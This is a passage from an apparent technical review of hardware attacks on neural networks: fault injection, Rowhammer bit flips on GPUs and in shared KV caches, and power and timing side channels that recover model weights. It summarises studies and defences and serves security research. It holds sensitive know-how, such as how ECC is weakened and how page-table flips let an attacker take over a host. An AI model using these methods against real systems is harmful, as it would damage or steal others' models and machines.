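Quantised executables contain more code because they have to convert values between scales. Chen and colleagues conclude that quantisation does not make the attack surface significantly smaller, although their counts are mixed. The number of vulnerable bits doubled in ResNet50, halved in GoogLeNet and fell by 60 per cent in DenseNet121. These changes made little difference to the attacker because thousands of usable bits remained in every case. Attacks took an average of 1.4 to 1.6 bit flips on quantised models and 1.0 to 1.4 on the others.

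Compiler settings also affect exposure to this attack. Optimised ResNet50 code had 8,091 vulnerable bits. Turning off operator fusion and other optimisations raised that number to 27,328, because the unfused program had far more code. Turning off AVX2, a set of instructions that process several numbers at once, shortened the code by 14 per cent but raised the number of vulnerable bits to 10,999. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bit flip in the simpler replacement instructions is more likely to produce another valid instruction.

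Some flips also biased the models toward particular digits. For 7,699 of the 9,803 vulnerable bits in the ResNet50 digit classifier, a flip made "1" the most likely output. One flip in the image generator, which normally draws all ten digits, made it draw almost only 1s and 9s.

Accidental flips rarely hit the code, because it is tiny compared with the weights. ResNet50 has 23.5 million weights, or 752 million bits in FP32, so only about one in 93,000 random flips across the weights and code would hit one of the 8,091 vulnerable code bits. Compilation therefore matters most when an attacker can choose which bit to flip. The evidence comes mainly from x86 processors, although Chen and colleagues report similar preliminary results for ARM.

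### What one skipped instruction does

A fault can also briefly disturb running code without changing the stored program. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used electromagnetic or laser pulses to make a 32-bit ARM microcontroller skip single instructions while it ran an 8-bit classifier that sorted pictures of clothing into ten categories. Without faults, the classifier was right on 77 of the 100 test images. The full-precision model had scored 91 per cent on the complete test set, but number overflows in the deployment software reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy.

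The first convolution has 32 filters, which the program computes in a loop. At the end of each pass, a branch instruction sends the processor back to start the next filter. If the processor skips that instruction, the loop ends and the remaining filters never run. In simulations on five sets of images, leaving the loop at the 17th filter left accuracy at 75 to 82 per cent, so the later filters contributed little. Leaving it at the first filter reduced accuracy to 10 per cent. Experiments with electromagnetic pulses closely matched the simulations, apart from some failed injections and crashes.

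When the loop ended at one of the first filters, the classifier repeated its answer to the previous image, because the memory for the layer's output still held the earlier results and the later layers processed those. With ten equally common classes in random order, the previous answer is right about one time in ten, so an accuracy of 10 per cent can look like random guessing when the classifier is repeating its previous answers. Gaine and colleagues give the example of an access-control system that admits an unauthorised person straight after an authorised one. Clearing the memory between images would prevent the repetition.

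The effect of skipping an instruction depends on how the programmer wrote the loop. Gaine and colleagues also simulated a version that used CMSIS-NN, ARM's library of neural-network routines, which rearranges a convolution into a matrix multiplication. Skipping one instruction in the first layer of this version made the model label 98 of 100 images as T-shirts.

Faults in the bias calculation did more harm than faults in the activation function. In the first fully connected layer, the researchers disturbed the instruction that stores a neuron's bias, which replaced the bias with a memory address, a much larger number. Across the four neurons they report, accuracy fell to between 26 and 41 per cent with the laser and between 35 and 56 per cent with electromagnetic pulses. This software stores biases in 8 bits, unlike the models whose wide bias tensors CoarseHammer attacks, but the narrow format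 gave no protection because the wrong number came from a 32-bit processor register. In simulation, limiting the neuron's output to between −2,048 and 2,048 restored the original accuracy.

Skipping the instruction that writes the zero in ReLU leaves a negative value in place. With the laser, this lowered accuracy only from 77 to 74 per cent. Electromagnetic pulses lowered it to 61 per cent, because some also forced positive values to zero. In an earlier study that Gaine and colleagues cite, attacks on activation functions likewise had to disturb more than half the neurons in a layer to succeed even half the time.

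The test program signalled when to inject each fault, as in the experiments by Moro and colleagues. Gaine and colleagues point out that loops produce recognisable electromagnetic patterns, which an attacker might use instead to time the faults.

### Faults while weights are in transit

Many accelerators keep weights in external memory and copy them into small on-chip buffers when a layer needs them. A fault during the copy gives the chip a wrong weight but leaves the stored original correct. Moro and colleagues produced this kind of fault on a microcontroller by using pulses to change a value on its way from flash memory.

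Mapping determines how often such transfers happen and how long an error lasts. If the chip reloads a layer's weights for every image, an attacker can try to disturb each transfer, but the next transfer removes the error. If the weights stay on the chip, the attacker has fewer transfers to disturb, but one faulty copy can affect every image until the chip reloads the weights.

On a shared FPGA, an attacker can cause these faults without touching the device. In Deep-Dup, a 2021 attack, one customer's circuit overloads the power supply it shares with another customer's accelerator. The accelerator then receives one group of weights twice, and the duplicate replaces the group that should have followed. Checking the weights in external memory would not reveal the fault, because that copy is unchanged.

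Other faults on FPGA accelerators are less specific. Gaine and colleagues cite one study in which disturbing the clock caused misclassifications, and another in which accuracy fell only after the supply voltage dropped by at least 25 per cent. Both kinds of disturbance can affect calculations as well as transfers, so these studies do not show how much harm comes from disturbing the transfers alone.

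### Rowhammer on graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run many large models, use their own kinds of DRAM. In the GPUHammer study, Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. They found eight bit flips in the RTX A6000, a workstation model with GDDR6 memory. They found none in the A100, which uses stacked memory called HBM2e, or in a laptop RTX 3080 with different GDDR6 chips. The other two may still be vulnerable. The A100's memory can correct single flips internally, which would hide them from the test.

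The researchers used four of the flips against five ImageNet classifiers with FP16 weights. A weak memory cell always affects the same bit position within a byte, and FP16 weights start at even-numbered bytes, so each cell affects the same bit of whichever weight occupies it. For two of the four cells, this was the top exponent bit. A single flip of that bit cut accuracy to 0.12 per cent or less, from original values between 57 and 80 per cent. The other two cells held fraction bits, and flipping those changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

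These results are the worst of 50 attempts with the model at different places in memory, but eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99 per cent of the original accuracy on average. None of the eight flips could hit the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight. The effect of a given weak cell depends on the number format. In an INT8 model, the two destructive cells would have raised a weight by 64 steps, a quarter of its range.

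At that stage ECC could stop the attack, because it corrects single-bit errors and all the flips were isolated. However, ECC is optional on these GPUs and often switched off. Turning it on takes up about 6 per cent of the memory, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 per cent in machine-learning tasks.

Three attacks from 2026 used GPU bit flips against page tables instead of weights. A page table translates a program's addresses into physical memory locations, so a flip in one of its entries can let the program reach someone else's memory. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUBreach Attack Enables Full CPU* (2026), GDDRHammer corrupts the last-level page table, while GeForge corrupts the last-level page directory. Both give the attacker access to the memory of the GPU and the host computer.

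*GPUBreach* (2026) reports an attack that leaks data, secretly alters GPU code and takes control of the host. An IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. The GPUBreach attack works even with the IOMMU on, whereas GDDRHammer and GeForge need it off.

Page-table attacks remove much of the benefit of a robust number format, because the attacker no longer needs a weak memory cell that stores a weight bit whose flip would harm the model. One suitable bit flip in a page table can let them read or rewrite any weight, even if the model is quantised or pruned.

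The attacks also reached more devices. Wan, Guo and colleagues' *GeForge* produced bit flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop GPU. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* gives the number as 1,171. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs researchers tested were vulnerable. In the same tests, the attacks failed on GPUs with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7 memory.

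### How GPUThor weakened the protection from ECC

Early GPU attacks produced few flips because they spent much of their time activating decoy rows, which divert the memory's built-in protection. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) activates the rows beside the target much more often than the decoys. The table compares the attacks with ECC off, and its last column converts the published flip counts into the density that simulations of CoarseHammer use.

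| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Flips per million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | 0.002 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | 0.002 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | 0.005 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | 0.09 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 8.5 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 8.7 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 13 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 44 |

GPUHammer's count is below the range used in those simulations (0.01 to 10), while GPUThor's counts are near or above the top of that range. This suggests that flips on these GPUs are no longer rare enough to protect a model's biases and normalisation weights. It is an inference, because the physical CoarseHammer attack used ordinary computer memory and the GPUThor study did not measure any model's accuracy.

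More flips also mean that some land close together, which can defeat ECC. The GPUs appear to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one flip in the group and detect two. With three flips, the hardware can treat the error as a single flip, change a fourth bit and pass on the wrong data. With ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within such groups across the four GPUs. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the doubles and both triples.

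Lin and colleagues could turn on ECC only on the A6000, because the other three GPUs were rented. They recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, about one per hour, and one silent corruption. After an uncorrectable error, this type of GPU stops every running program and needs a reset, so a company serving a model would face an outage rather than wrong answers. The researchers estimate that repeated attacks could keep a cloud machine offline for about 5.5 hours a day.

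However, programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds after such an error. That was long enough for Lin and colleagues to use a corrupted page table to take control of the host, provided the IOMMU was off. The silent corruption allowed the same takeover with the IOMMU on. ECC still made the attack much slower. Finding suitable bit flips on the A6000 took about four days with ECC, whereas the whole attack took about a minute without it.

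ECC also remains useful for protecting the weights. In the A6000 tests without ECC, fewer than 0.2 per cent of flips shared a 16-byte group with another flip, so ECC would have corrected nearly all of them. But it now offers much less assurance against an attacker who needs only one suitable error in a page table.

GPUThor did not work on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 devices tested. To tamper directly with another user's model, an attacker also needs their own data in the same memory bank as the victim's. Some cloud services prevent this by dividing a GPU's memory between customers or giving each customer a whole GPU.

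### How one cache block can affect many requests

A running language model creates another target, the KV cache, which stores attention keys and values so that the model does not have to recompute them for earlier tokens. Many requests to a service begin with the same instructions. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, keeps one copy of the cached data for that shared beginning, divided into blocks of typically 16 tokens, and every request with the same beginning reads those blocks.

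Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, used software to flip bits in these blocks. In each of 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, they flipped one bit of a randomly chosen BF16 value and compared the model's replies with those it gave to the same requests before the flip. The replies matched exactly in all 60 control trials, which had no flip. The table gives results for six of the 16 bit positions, with 150 trials each.

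| Flipped bit | Requests with a changed reply | Trials with incoherent or repetitive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 19.8% | 0 |
| Highest fraction bit | 42.7% | 0 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 45.0% | 0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 54.2% | 24 |
| Highest exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 |
| Sign bit | 45.9% | 0 |

As with weights, flipping the top exponent bit did by far the most damage. But flipping even the lowest fraction bit, which changes a value by less than 1 per cent, altered a fifth of the replies, probably because the model always picked the most likely next token. A tiny change can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the rest of the reply then follows from the new choice.

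Flips in 13 of the 16 positions almost always left the replies readable. In one example, a flip changed the model's suggested names for an atom from "Hydrogen" and "Helium" to "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen". Yamamoto and Matsuura counted any difference in tokens as a change, so their percentages include harmless rewording. They did not measure how often a correct answer became wrong.

The share of replies that changed was about the same for batches of 2 to 32 requests, so a sign-bit flip would change, on average, about one reply in a batch of two and about 15 in a batch of 32. Requests with a different beginning were unaffected in all 120 trials that tested this. An operator who watches the whole service could miss the problem, because most customers may still receive normal replies.

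The error can also persist until the server removes the corrupted block or restarts, because vLLM does not rewrite finished blocks and tends to keep those that requests use often. In another experiment with two models, the researchers sent 100 more requests after each flip and found no significant decline in the rate of changed replies.

Checking the weights cannot reveal this fault, because it does not change them. The server calculates the cached values from the weights and the prompt, so they do not exist when someone verifies the model file. Yamamoto and Matsuura instead computed a checksum for each block when the server first stored it, and compared it whenever a request reused the block. This detected all 120 flips in a test, with no false alarms. A flip that occurs between the check and the GPU's next read can still affect one batch.

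Nobody has yet shown a complete physical attack on these shared blocks. An attacker would have to find out whether a block is in the cache, which response times can reveal, and then flip a bit at its exact location. An earlier attack, CacheTrap, used Rowhammer to flip bits in a single request's temporary cache. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and proposed a fix. The maintainers declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

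## Does quantisation make weights easier to recover from power and electromagnetic traces?

Quantisation gives an attacker fewer values to try for each weight, but there is little evidence that it reduces the number of measurements needed to tell those values apart. When an attacker tests guesses with correlation power analysis (CPA), the number format determines how many guesses there are and what the chip's arithmetic leaks. The attacker can also infer facts about the weights from the quantisation scheme before measuring anything.

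### How many values there are to try

An INT8 weight has 256 possible values and an FP32 weight has about 4.3 billion, but attackers rarely need to search every floating-point bit pattern.

In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered FP32 weights from measurements of an 8-bit microcontroller. The chip stored the product of a weight and a known input one byte at a time, and its emissions varied with the Hamming weight of each byte. Multiplying two floating-point numbers multiplies their significant digits and adds their exponents, so an attacker can first find the weight's fraction, using only the bytes that hold the product's fraction, and then find the weight's sign and exponent.

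In one version of the attack, the researchers searched for only the top seven of the 23 fraction bits, which leaves 128 candidates. They searched for the sign and exponent separately, which adds 512 combinations, for a total of 640 guesses. In one test, the attack recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625, the nearest value with seven fraction bits. For weights up to 1.27, this rounding changes the value by at most 0.004, while converting to INT8 at a scale of 0.01 can change it by 0.005. The recovered weight can therefore be closer to the original than the owner's quantised version is.

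Another version tried values in steps of 0.01 and used 1,000 traces for each weight. Batina and colleagues needed about twice as many measurements on a 32-bit ARM microcontroller.

Attackers can also shorten the list by assuming a range for the weights. The table gives the number of bit patterns in each format and how many remain under restrictions that researchers have used.

| Format | Bit patterns | Candidates after restriction | Restriction |
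|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4.3 billion | 640 | seven fraction bits, then sign and exponent |
| FP16 | 65,536 | about 35,300 | values from −5 to 5 |
| BF16 | 65,536 | about 8,500 | magnitudes from 10^−10 to 1 |
| INT8 | 256 | 256 | none |
| INT4 | 16 | 16 | none |
| Binary | 2 | 2 | none |

The BF16 range comes from *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), which found that it covers the weights in the first layer of the language model Llama 3.2 1B. *Kraken* counts 5,106 candidates, but BF16 has 128 values between each power of two and the next, which gives about 8,500 over this range.

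Quantisation can also lengthen the list of candidates an attacker must test, because some chips combine several small weights in one calculation. *BarraCUDA* reported extracting INT8 weights from the first layer of an image classifier whose input had a single channel, so each new partial sum depended on only one unknown weight. With more channels, each new sum would depend on several. Four INT8 weights have 256^4 combinations, about 4.3 billion, which is as many as the possible bit patterns of one FP32 weight. An attacker who controls the layer's inputs can avoid this problem by setting all but one of them to zero.

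### Why a short list is not enough

The length of the list has only a modest effect on how many traces an attacker needs. If wrong guesses behave like random noise, the best of N wrong guesses reaches a correlation of about √(2 ln N / n) after n traces. The right guess, with a true correlation of ρ, stands out once

n > 2 ln N / ρ²

For a correlation of 0.05, this gives about 4,400 traces for INT8, 8,900 for a 16-bit format and 17,700 for FP32. Going from FP32 to INT8 reduces the number of candidates by a factor of 17 million but the number of traces only by a factor of four. Even this fourfold reduction assumes that the correlation stays the same, but changing the format changes the arithmetic that produces it.

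Some wrong guesses can also predict the same Hamming weight as the right one, because doubling a weight only shifts the bits of its product, as with 21 and 42 in the earlier example. With positive inputs, the 127 positive INT8 codes fall into only 64 groups. One group contains 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, which all predict the same Hamming weight for every input, so more traces cannot separate them. The attacker needs a different signal, such as the running sum to which the chip adds the product, where doubling the weight no longer just shifts the bits.

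A long list of candidate values does not protect a weight much either. *Guess My Weight* (2026) reports an attack that used measured traces to recover all 32 bits of a floating-point weight on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The attack was profiled, meaning that the attacker first measured a device with known values to learn how it leaks. The search began with coarse guesses and refined them in stages. It found the exact weight in 99 per cent of attempts with 171 traces, and in every attempt with 263 or more. The target was a first-layer weight multiplied by a known input, which is easier to recover than a weight deep in the network.

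### Rounding can hide a floating-point weight

Integer arithmetic may make it easier to recover weights exactly because it does not round while adding products. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding can make two different weights produce the same result.

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who saw the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum, without noise. Under such conditions, an attacker can recover a full key of the AES cipher from fewer than ten traces. But with 150,000 traces from an eight-layer FP16 image classifier, the simulated attack still recovered some weights incorrectly.

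In their simulation, the correct weight and an adjacent FP16 value gave the same rounded product for about a quarter of inputs, on average. Adding the product to a running sum made different weights give the same result more often. Suppose the sum is 8, the next weight is 0.212 and its input is 1. FP16 values just above 8 are 0.0078 apart, but values near 0.212 are only 0.00012 apart. About 64 neighbouring weights therefore produce the same new sum, and no measurement of that sum can distinguish them.

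In an INT8 model, changing a weight's code from 42 to 43 changes the sum by the value of the input. A 32-bit register keeps that difference without rounding, however large the sum has become, although two different sums can still have the same number of 1 bits.

Qaiss and colleagues did not test integers, so this advantage is an inference from how the arithmetic works. It depends on the width of the sum as well as the format of the weights. In the version of Llama that Horvath and colleagues attacked, the graphics card multiplied BF16 values but added the products in FP32. The product of two BF16 numbers needs at most 16 significant bits and FP32 has 24, so the multiplication loses no precision and the additions lose much less than they would in FP16.

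An attacker may not need exact weights. With 5,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues built a copy of the eight-layer classifier that matched the original's accuracy. Deeper networks needed many more traces. VGG-11 took 20,000, and 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. The attack must recover the layers in order because it uses the weights already recovered to calculate the next layer's inputs, so errors in early layers spread to later ones.

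Noise also affected how hard the weights were to recover, beyond the effect of their format. At a realistic noise level, recovering just the first layer took more than ten million traces, and a shorter list of candidates does not reduce that noise.

### The same classifier in three formats

In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) attacked floating-point, fixed-point (integers with an agreed scale) and binary versions of a two-layer digit classifier. They recovered the weights and biases from timing differences, using the power trace to see when each operation began and ended.

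The floating-point attack worked because the microcontroller had no floating-point hardware and did the arithmetic in software, where the time for a multiplication depended on the fractions of both numbers. An attacker could time a weight's multiplication with many inputs, match the timings against a table prepared in advance, and recover the weight's top seven fraction bits.

The attacker recovered the exponents from the timing of ReLU, which differed for positive and negative sums. The attacker raised one input until the sum changed sign, and the input value at that point gave the size of the weight relative to the bias. This method finds a layer's exponents only up to a shared power of two, but in a ReLU network that factor does not change which class scores highest.

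The fixed-point attack relied on ReLU alone. In Maji and colleagues' example, the bias is 108 and the weights have four bits. With all other inputs at zero, a weight of −3 brings the sum to zero at an input of 36, since 108 − 3 × 36 = 0. A weight of −7 makes the sum negative at an input of 16. The attacker does not know the bias at first, but only certain biases fit the inputs at which the sum reaches or crosses zero for all the weights.

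Coarse quantisation did help the attacker in this case. The fixed-point table needs only 1,024 entries, for weight magnitudes from 1 to 8 and bias magnitudes from 1 to 128, and it works for any processor. For floating-point weights, the attacker has to measure a new table for each type of processor. Finer integer weights would be harder to separate. With a bias of 108, for example, weights of −60 and −100 would both change the sign at an input of 2, so the attacker would need further tests with other inputs switched on.

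Binary weights were the simplest to recover. The program added the input directly if the weight was 1 but negated it first if the weight was −1, which took longer. An attacker could therefore recover all of a neuron's weights from the timing of its additions and then find the bias from ReLU.

Maji and colleagues recovered the floating-point parameters to within 1 per cent and the fixed-point and binary ones exactly. On two other microcontrollers, they also measured the timing differences that the floating-point and fixed-point attacks rely on. The results show that all three formats can leak a complete small model, but not which format is hardest to attack, because each attack used a different method. The attacker also had to choose the inputs and time individual operations, and such timing is much harder on an accelerator that performs many operations at once.

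The researchers removed the timing differences by replacing floating-point multiplication with a fixed-point version that always takes the same time, but CPA still recovered the weight from the multiplication's power use. The top byte of the product gave the sign and the lowest byte gave the magnitude.

Two's complement makes the sign particularly visible because a small negative number starts with a long run of ones. In a 32-bit register, 42 contains three ones and −42 contains 29. In floating point, the two differ only in the sign bit. Converting a model to integers can therefore strengthen part of the power signal while closing a timing channel.

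### An INT8 attack in simulation

In *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), Jap, Breier and colleagues studied an INT8 version of GoogleNet, an ImageNet classifier with about 6.8 million parameters. OpenVINO is a toolkit for running networks on small devices. All the recovery results are simulated. The researchers measured several boards beforehand, but only to estimate how unevenly the bits of a value leak.

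The attack tried all 256 candidates for a weight, using 100,000 simulated traces with a fixed level of noise. A similar attack on the addition that follows recovered the biases. The original model ranked the correct category first for 62.36 per cent of images.

| How the bits leak | What the attacker assumes | Correct weights | Correct biases | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost equally | all bits leak equally | 80.7% | 29.6% | 61.36% |
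| very unequally | all bits leak equally | 33.5% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| very unequally | the true leakage of each bit | 46.7% | 100% | 59.29% |

Even with only 256 candidates and 100,000 traces, the attack got between a fifth and two thirds of the weights wrong. Jap and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how well the attacker's leakage model fits the device, and they expect the second case to be rare in practice.

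The copies' accuracy tracked errors in the biases more closely than errors in the weights. In the failed copy, the average weight was wrong by 1.04 codes, less than the 1.86 and 2 in the two successful ones. But its average bias was wrong by about 26,000, compared with 0.19 in the first case and zero in the third. This suggests that the bias errors made the copy fail, which would fit the damage that bit flips cause in high-precision tensors. An attacker trying to steal a quantised model may therefore need to recover its few high-precision values more accurately than its many low-precision ones.

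The biases also show that a parameter with more possible values isn't always harder to recover. The attacker who knew the true leakage recovered every bias but fewer than half the weights, even though biases must have far more than 256 possible values for an average error of 26,000 to be possible.

The simulation warrants caution because the paper gives the average leakage per bit as 1 in one place and 0 in another, and the Hamming-weight model fits only the first. The attack also uses random inputs. Qaiss and colleagues found that random images made most layers harder to attack than natural images did, because the random images produced less variety deeper in the network. The simulation also assumes that the attacker knows each layer's inputs. In a real network, the attacker would have to calculate them from the weights already recovered, including any wrong ones.

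Jap and colleagues say that storing parameters in 8 bits makes recovery much more precise. However, they did not simulate a floating-point version, so their results do not show how much of the success came from quantisation.

### Binary networks on FPGAs

Recovering a binary weight can take many measurements, even though it has only two possible values. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes a power attack on a binary digit classifier running on an FPGA. The network had three layers of 1,024 neurons. The attackers needed 45,000 measurements to distinguish the correct guess with 99.99 per cent confidence, and they had to know the architecture and details of the circuit.

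Another attack in the survey needed 100,000 traces to recover nine integer weights from a different FPGA, while the profiled attack on the Cortex-M4 found an exact 32-bit weight with 171 traces. The chips, the attackers' preparation and the tests for success all differ, so these figures cannot measure the effect of precision. They show that other differences can easily outweigh the number of candidates.

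Physical attacks on binary networks can also target the user's data. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020) describes an attack in which a circuit on the same FPGA as a binary network sensed small changes in the chip's voltage. The attackers recovered recognisable images of all ten digits, and the method worked on four boards, including FPGAs in Amazon's cloud. They left weight extraction for future work. The small set of possible weights does not reduce the number of candidates in this attack, because the attacker is guessing pixel values.

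### What the scale gives away

Quantisation can reveal something about the weights before the attack begins. Converters often derive the scale from the largest weight in a group, as in the earlier INT8 example. With codes from −127 to 127, at least one weight in every group must then be stored as −127 or 127. Horvath and colleagues point out that this tells an attacker something about each group if they know the group size, as they can for open-source models.

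The information is small. Take a block of 32 weights and suppose that all 255 codes are equally likely. The whole block then contains 32 × log₂ 255, or about 256 bits of information. The chance that a random block includes at least one extreme code is

1 − (253/255)^32 ≈ 0.22

Learning that it does gives the attacker −log₂ 0.22, or about 2.2 bits, of information. The attacker still does not know which of the 32 weights is extreme, or whether it is positive or negative.

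Real weights cluster near zero, so extreme codes are rarer than if all codes were equally likely, and knowing that a block contains one gives more information. If each weight in a block of 32 had a one in 1,000 chance of being extreme, this knowledge would give about 5 bits. With 4-bit codes from −7 to 7, all equally likely, a block of 32 almost always contains an extreme code by chance, so knowing this gives only about 0.015 bits. An extreme code is also no longer guaranteed when a converter deliberately clips the largest weights, because the maximum no longer sets the scale, although clipping itself produces extreme codes.

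The rule is probably more useful for checking a stolen model than for recovering it. If a recovered block contains no extreme code, at least one of its weights must be wrong. The attacker could then recheck the weights whose best candidates were nearly tied.

Knowing the scale itself can help much more. Some software stores weights as 8-bit integers but converts them back to floating point before multiplying. An attacker who knows that the scale is 0.01 needs to test only multiples of 0.01, so a floating-point weight again has at most 256 candidates. An attacker who knows only the integer codes can tell the relative sizes of the weights in a block, but also needs the scales to rebuild the network, and these are often stored in a wider format.

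### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of quantisation, researchers would have to attack the same model on the same device in several formats and count the traces needed to make equally good copies. Maji and colleagues' attacks on three versions of the digit classifier come closest, but they relied on different signals for different versions. *BarraCUDA* reports extracting first-layer weights from the same classifier configuration in both FP16 and INT8, but this does not establish which format needs fewer traces under equal conditions.

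A careful comparison would have to separate the effect of the number format from the effect of how the chip handles it. Moving from FP16 to INT8 reduces the number of candidate values for each weight, which makes the attack easier. It can also change the multiplication routine, the width of the running sum and the number of weights in each operation, and these changes could make the attack harder. The present evidence does not support a general estimate of how many fewer traces an attacker needs after quantisation, or even a firm conclusion that the attacker needs fewer.

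## Does parallel hardware hide the weights?

Parallel hardware can hide a weight from an attacker who measures the whole chip's power use, but it can make the attack easier when many processing elements use the same weight at once. The outcome depends on how the mapping divides weights and inputs among the elements, and on how small a part of the chip the attacker can measure.

### Noise from neighbouring elements

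A power trace records the sum of everything the chip is doing. In CPA, the attacker usually predicts the power use of one element, so the power that the other elements use is noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two:

SNR = variance of the target element's power / variance of all other power

The ratio uses variances because a constant power draw, however large, has no effect on a correlation.

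If n elements vary equally in their power use and work on unrelated data, with no other noise, the SNR is 1/(n − 1) and the correct guess has a correlation of 1/√n with the trace. By the earlier formula for CPA, attacking an array of 64 elements therefore takes 64 times as many traces as attacking a single element. This noise slows the attack, but an attacker can overcome it with more measurements.

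Large accelerators have far more elements. Potluri and Koushanfar give the example of a 256-by-256 array, where the work on each weight adds noise to measurements of the others, and conclude that no correlation with a single weight would remain. Under the ideal assumptions above, however, the correlation would be 1/256, and separating 256 candidates would take about 730,000 traces. A real chip would be harder to attack because its power supply smooths the signal and measuring equipment has limited resolution.

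### When every element receives the same input

The parallel elements of a neural network accelerator often process related data. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) studies an array in which each element computes one neuron of a fully connected layer. At each step, all the elements receive the same input, multiply it by their own weights, and add the products to their own 32-bit registers. Because they share this input, the elements' power use is statistically dependent.

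The earlier example of weights 42 and 43, with inputs of 1, 3 and 5, shows why this confuses an attacker. If two elements hold these weights, the attacker measures the sum of their products' Hamming weights for each input: 3 + 4 = 7, 6 + 2 = 8 and 4 + 6 = 10. For the wrong candidate 19, the predicted Hamming weights are 3, 4 and 6. Each is four less than the measured total, so the correlation is 1. The correct weights, 42 and 43, have correlations of only 0.14 and 0.65.

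Such coincidences are easy to find with just three inputs, and more inputs could rule out 19. In a large enough array, however, some wrong candidate tends to match the combined pattern better than the correct weights do. More traces would then only measure that misleading match more precisely.

Brosch and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each array size, with random 8-bit weights and inputs and no electrical noise. The correct weight ranked first among the guesses up to about ten elements when they attacked the first multiplication, and up to about 15 when they attacked later results. Later results are easier to tell apart because each register holds a sum of several products, but they also depend on more weights, which the attacker may have to guess together. Two 8-bit weights have 65,536 possible combinations, and eight have 2^64.

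The researchers described how the correct guess's correlation falls with the number of elements n using the curve

ρ(n) = a × e^(−bn) + c

The constants depend on the hardware and on which result the attacker targets. For the eighth result, with four elements, the curve gives 0.482 × e^(−0.507 × 4) + 0.393, or about 0.46. The table gives the values for three of the published curves.

| Result attacked | a | b | c | 1 element | 4 elements | 15 elements |
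|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.369 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Fourth | 0.439 | 0.456 | 0.431 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Eighth | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.393 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The curve fits badly at one element, where the simulation gives a correlation of exactly 1. For larger arrays, the curve levels off at c and does not approach zero. Fifteen elements with unrelated data would give a correlation of about 0.26, lower than any value in the last column. The attack still fails with shared inputs because the wrong guesses also correlate with the trace, so a high correlation does not mean an easy target. The first result has the highest correlation at 15 elements but becomes unrecoverable soonest.

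Brosch and colleagues then built the array on an FPGA and recorded 100,000 power traces for each size. Even with one element, they could not recover a weight from the first multiplication, because loading the next input affected the traces more than storing the result did. They attacked the second result instead, and about 20,000 traces were enough to recover its two weights together. The correct pair had a correlation of 0.79, only slightly higher than the best wrong pair's 0.77. In simulation, the best wrong guess had reached only about 0.2.

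At about eight elements, no correct guess ranked first any longer. The limit was the same when the researchers attacked the eighth result, assuming the attacker already knew the earlier weights. A test with weights from a trained digit classifier gave similar results.

These limits apply to 8-bit values, whole-chip power measurements and an FPGA running at 1 MHz. Brosch and colleagues argue that other bit widths would change only the number of candidates, but they did not test any. The slow clock helped the attacker, because at higher speeds the capacitors on the supply line blend the power use of successive clock cycles. But the attack modelled one element at a time, and an attacker who could model several together, or measure only part of the array, might learn more about the weights. The researchers estimate that a probe would have to isolate four or fewer elements to recover weights from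 their FPGA.

They also conclude that if attackers can measure only overall power, designs with more than 15 such elements do not need masking, a defence that mixes random numbers into the calculation. This is risky advice for a product that an attacker can open, and the limit of 15 comes from attacks that predict the power of a single element.

### Systolic arrays and chosen inputs

In a systolic array, elements pass data to their neighbours at every clock cycle, so they may be working on different inputs at the same time. Yoshida and colleagues attacked a 3-by-3 systolic array on an FPGA in 2020. According to Brosch and colleagues, the different inputs made the noise independent, and several rounds of CPA reduced it enough to extract the weights. Potluri and Koushanfar describe the result as only a partial success, so it is weak evidence that nine elements with different inputs are easier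 to attack than nine with the same input, although the statistics support that conclusion.

Some systolic arrays give several elements the same input. Brosch and colleagues cite another nine-element design that combines one input with nine weights at a time, and they expect it to be hard to attack on a real device. Some designs, such as the 8-by-8 array UltraTrail, combine both kinds of noise. Each row of UltraTrail multiplies one input by eight weights while the other 56 elements process different data.

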